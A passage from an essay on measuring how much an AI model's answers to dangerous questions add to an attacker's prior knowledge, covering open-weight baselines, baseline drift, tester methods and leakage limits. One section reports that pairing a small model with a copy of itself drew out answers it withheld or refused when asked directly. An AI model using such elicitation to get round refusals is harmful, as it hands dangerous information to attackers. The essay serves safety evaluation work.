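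That baseline should leave out the provider's other models. If an older model from the same company also gives the answer, counting it would let the company excuse one leak by pointing to another, when it could stop both. Models with published weights belong in the baseline, because nobody can recall the copies. Rival companies' closed models are less clear-cut, since a rival could add a filter next month, so a careful provider would report leakage with and without those models in the baseline.

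A prior also shouldn't treat everything available as known. The novices in Zhang's trial often scored well below the models they used, so an open-weight model's accuracy is a poor estimate of its user's prior. Many people also can't run the best of these models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report in which one leading model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs 64 or more specialised chips in Mozilla's configuration. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top one on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An attacker could pay a hosting company to run the largest models, but the company would know which model the attacker was using and might be able to monitor that use.

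### A drifting baseline

The release of a better open-weight model can suddenly change the leakage from every other model's answers. If it raises the novice's prior from 0.25 to 0.70, the leakage from the same stated answer falls from 1.83 bits to 0.42. Under the invented limit of 0.5 bits, the answer now passes after failing before, even though the novice who reads it ends up 95 per cent sure in both cases.

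This drift is fast. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on a different index. On cyber tasks the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

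These figures could be too low, since an analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. They also don't measure knowledge of biological weapons, and that knowledge may not spread at the same speed as general ability. Still, a provider that sets a novice's prior today should expect it to be out of date within a year, perhaps a few months.

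Drift can also hide a large total gain (see the previous section). Suppose four companies release models in turn, and each model's answer raises the novice's belief a little further than the last.

| Release | Belief before | Belief after | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

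Every company stays under 0.5 bits, whereas a fixed baseline would reveal the full 1.83 bits. Publishing the attacker's final belief next to the leakage would also help, because that belief would still show how much the novice knows after reading the answer.

A partial hint can leak more as the reader's prior rises. A hint with a k of 4 leaks 0.31 bits to a reader with a prior of 0.05. If open-weight models raise that prior to 0.25, the same hint leaks 0.68 bits, because the reader now knows enough to use it. A provider therefore can't assume a response it approved last year is still safe.

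The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise argues that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm an open-weight model could do later, since users can modify the model and weaken its safeguards. It recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations. For a provider measuring leakage, an obvious trigger would be the release of an open-weight model that outperforms those in its baseline.

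### Testing recruited people

The most direct way to find a prior is to give people the forbidden question, or a harmless substitute of similar difficulty, and let them use whatever resources the baseline includes. The internet-only groups in the uplift trials came close to this, although most of those trials recorded participants' scores rather than their beliefs.

To learn what people believe, a tester can ask each person to give every option a probability and pay them for accuracy, using a rule that makes honest reporting pay best. For example, if someone gives an option probability q, the tester could pay 1 − (1 − q)² if the option is correct and 1 − q² if it is wrong. If the person's real belief is p, the expected payment changes with q at the rate 2(p − q), so it is highest when q equals p. Someone who is 40 per cent sure expects 0.76 for saying so and only 0.51 for claiming to be 90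 per cent sure.

This rule rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly, but they can still misjudge what they know. Many of Zhang's participants were certain of wrong answers. The tester therefore needs a probability for every option. The prior is the probability the person gave the correct option, even if they were more confident in another.

Small samples leave a wide range of possible priors. If 12 of 48 recruits answer correctly, the 95 per cent range for the true share is roughly 15 to 39 per cent. If the model then states the answer and everyone has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the leakage could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.7 bits.

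Questions without listed options are harder still. If none of 50 recruits gives the right answer, the true share of people who would give it could be from zero to about 6 per cent. The leakage from a believed answer is therefore at least 3.8 bits, but the test sets no upper limit. A tester would need thousands of people to distinguish a prior of 0.001 from one of 0.0001, a difference that changes the leakage by more than 3 bits.

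The method also assumes that recruits resemble attackers. Recruits are usually law-abiding people who work for a few hours or weeks, while a determined attacker may spend a year on the problem and so start with a higher prior. This difference makes the test overstate the leakage from stated answers, which errs on the side of caution, but it can make the test understate the leakage from hints. If recruits start at 0.01 and real attackers at 0.27, a hint with a k of 4 would leak 0.08 bits to the recruits and 0.68 bits to the attackers.

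### Using a weaker language model

A small language model costs much less to test than human volunteers. The tester can read off the probability it gives to each option, repeat the measurement as often as needed, and avoid teaching volunteers dangerous material. The method assumes that the small model's ignorance is like a person's. Experiments by Glukhov and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the model provides a dependable prior.

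One problem is that the result depends on the attacker model. In the comparison described earlier, Glukhov and colleagues measured an average leakage on biology questions of 0.95 with one attacker model and 0.59 with another. Chance could explain the gap, but if it is real, a provider could cut its reported leakage by more than a third just by choosing the second model. In the published version of their work, they report differences among three attacker models and warn that such models are hard to compare, partly because they start with different probabilities.

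A stand-in can also start with a false belief. On one biology question, an attacker model gave the correct option a probability of 10 per cent and a wrong option 84 per cent. After the exchange it gave the correct option 98.5 per cent, a leakage of about 3.25 bits. A blind guesser who reached the same final belief would have gained 1.95 bits. The other 1.3 bits come from this model's initial mistake, and there is no reason to think human novices would share it.

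Glukhov and colleagues also left out questions on which the attacker model initially gave any option a probability above about 97 per cent. This is sensible if the aim is to study how attackers learn, but the averages then cover only questions where the model was not already nearly certain of an answer. Different attacker models may also have been tested on different sets of questions. A provider that wants to measure leakage over every forbidden question would have to include the omitted ones.

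The second reason for doubt is that asking a model directly may not reveal what it knows. In the first version of the work, Glukhov and colleagues counted how often a small model gave an affirmative answer, meaning one with relevant information, to 30 questions from each of three sets. They compared asking the model directly with letting it work with another model, either a copy of itself or a much larger one.

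| Question set | Asked directly | Helped by a copy of itself | Helped by the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden Questions | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful Behaviours | 19 | 27 | 23 |
| DangerousQA | 8 | 26 | 27 |
| Total out of 90 | 47 | 83 | 80 |

A copy contains no information that the original lacks. Affirmative answers on the first set rose from 20 to all 30, so the direct question must have understated what information the model contained or would disclose. Withheld answers seem to explain part of the gap, since 18 of the 30 direct replies on DangerousQA were empty and four contained refusals.

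The totals show how much this can distort a measurement. Help from the larger model seems to add 33 affirmative answers compared with asking directly, but it adds none compared with help from a copy. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes baselines harder to establish, and that it is hard to separate what a deployed model adds from what a strong attacker already had.

These numbers are rough because the raters were not independent of the project and judged relevance rather than correctness, and because the larger model's safety training limited its help. They are still a good reason to use a better control, in which the stand-in works with a copy of itself for as long as it works with the model under test, and only the difference counts as leakage.

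Even with this control, a small language model differs from a human novice. It may have been trained on more chemistry than any student has read and still fail to follow a simple explanation. Stand-ins are therefore least useful for deciding whether a human beginner would stay below a fixed limit. They are more useful for comparing two filters on the same questions, because the stand-in's prior is the same for both filters.

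### Asking specialists

Specialists can estimate priors for questions too dangerous to put to volunteers. They know which facts are in textbooks and which mistakes beginners usually make. But they have to imagine not knowing something they have known for years, which people tend to do badly.

In Hong's laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group to finish the core tasks, and 6.6 per cent did. Only five people finished, so this is weak evidence, but we would expect people who find the tasks easy to overestimate how many novices can do them. Such an error is dangerous because it makes leakage look smaller. If specialists put a novice's prior at 0.50 when it is really 0.25, the leakage from a stated answer appears to be 0.88 bits instead of 1.83.

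Breaking the question of a novice's prior into smaller ones may help, particularly if others can check the answers. A provider could ask specialists how many novices would find the key document, and how sure those who found it and those who didn't would be. Suppose the specialists say that 30 per cent would find it and reach a belief of 0.80, while the rest would stay at 0.10. A tester could check the 30 per cent figure by watching a few dozen people search.

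The provider should then calculate leakage separately for each of the two groups, because average leakage differs from the leakage to an attacker with the average prior. Here a stated answer leaks 2.23 bits on average, but 1.53 bits to an attacker with the average prior, 0.31.

Disagreement among specialists about a prior matters less when their estimates all lead to the same decision. If three specialists put one attacker's prior at 0.05, 0.25 and 0.60, their estimates imply leakages of 4.04, 1.83 and 0.63 bits. All three exceed a limit of 0.5 bits, so the provider can block the answer without deciding who is right. The risk models for cyber attacks showed that specialists disagree most about how many attackers there are, and a prior for one type of attacker does not depend on that number.

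### Studying past offenders

Basing the prior on evidence about real attackers avoids the risk that volunteers and models are too unlike them. Court records, seized notes and search histories may show what training an offender had and which wrong ideas they pursued. A provider can also look at the first messages from accounts it has banned, because a question often shows what the person asking it already knows.

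Evidence from known cases seldom gives a probability for a particular answer. It is more useful for deciding which types of attacker belong in the prior set, but it covers only attackers who were caught. Suppose half of all attackers are novices and half are experts, and investigators catch 60 per cent of the novices but 10 per cent of the experts. Novices would then make up 86 per cent of the known cases, and an analyst who treated those cases as representative would wrongly conclude that experts are rare.

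With so few cases, some types of attacker can be missing by chance. A type that accounts for a fifth of all cases will be absent from about one in nine random samples of ten. So a type's absence from the record is little reason to leave it out of the prior set.

Records of past offenders may also be a poor guide to who will attack with new tools. If untrained people rarely attempted a difficult attack because they expected to fail, the records will contain mostly trained offenders. A model that makes the attack easier could lead untrained people to try it. Banned accounts are more recent evidence, but a user whose first message looks well informed may be a novice who has already asked a different model.

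### Assuming equal probabilities

A provider with no data can give every option the same probability. This takes no work, and two assessors who use the same list of options always get the same prior. But it assumes that the attacker knows the list and has no reason to prefer any option on it.

The result depends on which options the question's writer includes. Adding four absurd options to a question with four lowers the prior from 0.25 to 0.125 and adds 0.95 bits to the leakage from a stated answer. But no attacker knows less than before, because anyone would reject the new options at once.

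A prior of equal odds also depends on what the provider counts. In the earlier example with four suppliers, one of them had 27 of the 30 warehouses. Equal odds on the suppliers give that one a probability of 0.25, but equal odds on the warehouses give it 0.90. If a model names that supplier and leaves the attacker 95 per cent sure, the leakage is 1.83 bits under the first prior and 0.07 bits under the second. Ignorance alone doesn't justify choosing one over the other.

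Equal odds are not the most cautious choice either, because someone with a false belief gains more from an answer they believe than a blind guesser does. The attacker model that began at 10 per cent on the correct option was below the 25 per cent that equal odds would assign. Equal probabilities work best as a reference point that everyone can reproduce, alongside at least one prior based on evidence.

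### Reporting the whole curve

Every method leaves a range of plausible priors, so a provider should report the leakage across that range. The main item in the report would be a graph with the attacker's prior on the horizontal axis and the leakage on the vertical axis. If each step along the horizontal axis doubles the prior, the leakage from the stated answer that leaves every attacker with a probability of 0.95 forms a straight line, falling by 0.95 bits per step. The provider can then mark each attacker on the line, with a bar for the uncertainty in their prior.

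This table gives the marks for an invented report on one question. The baseline is the internet plus the open-weight models available on a stated date, and the limit is 0.5 bits.

| Attacker | Prior and range | Leakage and range (bits) | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who does not use an open-weight model | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.37) | 1.83 (2.73 to 1.29) | 20% | Fails throughout the range |
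| Novice who uses one | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.80) | 0.42 (0.75 to 0.24) | 60% | Depends on the prior |
| Specialist | 0.90 (0.80 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.24 to 0) | 20% | Passes throughout the range |

The most useful number to add is the prior at which the decision would change. For a stated answer with a final belief of 0.95, setting the leakage equal to the limit and solving for the prior gives

p = 0.95 × 2^(−limit / 0.95)

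With a limit of 0.5 bits, the answer fails for anyone whose prior is below about 0.66 and passes for anyone whose prior is above it. Finding this threshold is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a conclusion depends on an uncertain assumption.

It also shows where more research would be worth paying for. The result is the same whether the first novice starts at 0.13 or 0.37. Only the range for the novice who uses an open-weight model includes 0.66. The provider should therefore spend its budget on testing what such novices can work out beforehand, and leave the other two estimates rough.

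A hint needs two such numbers because its leakage is largest at a middle prior. With k = 4 and the same limit, the hint fails for attackers whose prior is between about 0.10 and 0.54 and passes for everyone else.

The average and the maximum belong below the graph. Here the average is 0.20 × 1.83 + 0.60 × 0.42 + 0.20 × 0.07, or about 0.63 bits, which fails. It would pass if novices without an open-weight model made up less than about 11 per cent of attackers and the other two groups stayed in the same proportion to each other. Readers who think 20 per cent is too high can see how far they would have to lower it to change the result.

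The maximum is 1.83 bits, and the provider has to report it with the set of priors used, which here are the central estimates for these three attackers. Using the low end of each range raises the maximum to 2.73 bits. Including someone with a false belief and a prior of 0.05 raises it to 4.04 bits. In this example the average and the maximum both fail, so the choice between them doesn't affect the result. The results would differ only if the share of novices without an open-weight model fell below 11 per cent.

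### From choosing a prior to choosing a limit

This format would settle some disputes, but others would become disputes about where to set the limit. Under the formula above, each limit implies a prior at which the decision changes.

| Limit (bits) | Prior at which the decision changes |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.22 |

A provider that wants its model to give this answer can now accept a prior of 0.25 and set the limit at 2 bits, instead of having to claim that novices are well informed. When a model states an answer, choosing the limit means choosing the least informed attacker the model may tell.

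How strict a leakage limit is also depends on the prior set. As Saeidian and colleagues note for their own measure, the smallest prior caps the possible leakage. If every attacker in the set starts with a prior of at least 0.25, leakage can't exceed 2 bits, so a 2-bit limit would approve every possible response. Readers therefore need to know which priors a limit covers in order to judge it.

It is also unclear whether the limit should be in bits. In the earlier ten-step project, an attacker's chance of getting each step right equals their belief, and any mistake ruins the project. Suppose a model's answers bring every attacker's belief to 0.95 at each step.

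| Prior at each step | Leakage per step (bits) | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 0.0001% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 3% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 35% | 60% |

Under a limit of 0.5 bits per step, the provider would approve the answers for an attacker whose prior is 0.70, even though the answers raise that attacker's chance of success from 3 to 60 per cent. Raising the prior from 0.25 to 0.70 cut the measured leakage by more than three quarters but cut the rise in the chance of success by only about 5 per cent. In a long project where mistakes stay hidden, a novice who already has a good open-weight model may still get nearly all of their chance of success from a slightly better one.

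A provider could instead set its limit on the chance of success and draw a second curve for it. The limit would then be a closer measure of harm, but someone would still have to decide how large a rise is acceptable and how many harmless users should be denied an answer to prevent a larger one. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework has no way to weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk. Measuring priors more carefully cannot provide one either, because the decision depends on how much people value the benefits and how much they value avoiding the risk.

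The format does make this judgement easier to see. A single leakage figure can obscure the choice of a convenient prior, but the graph shows the chosen limit next to the attackers it lets through. Providers could make a convenient choice even harder by publishing the limit before they measure the priors.
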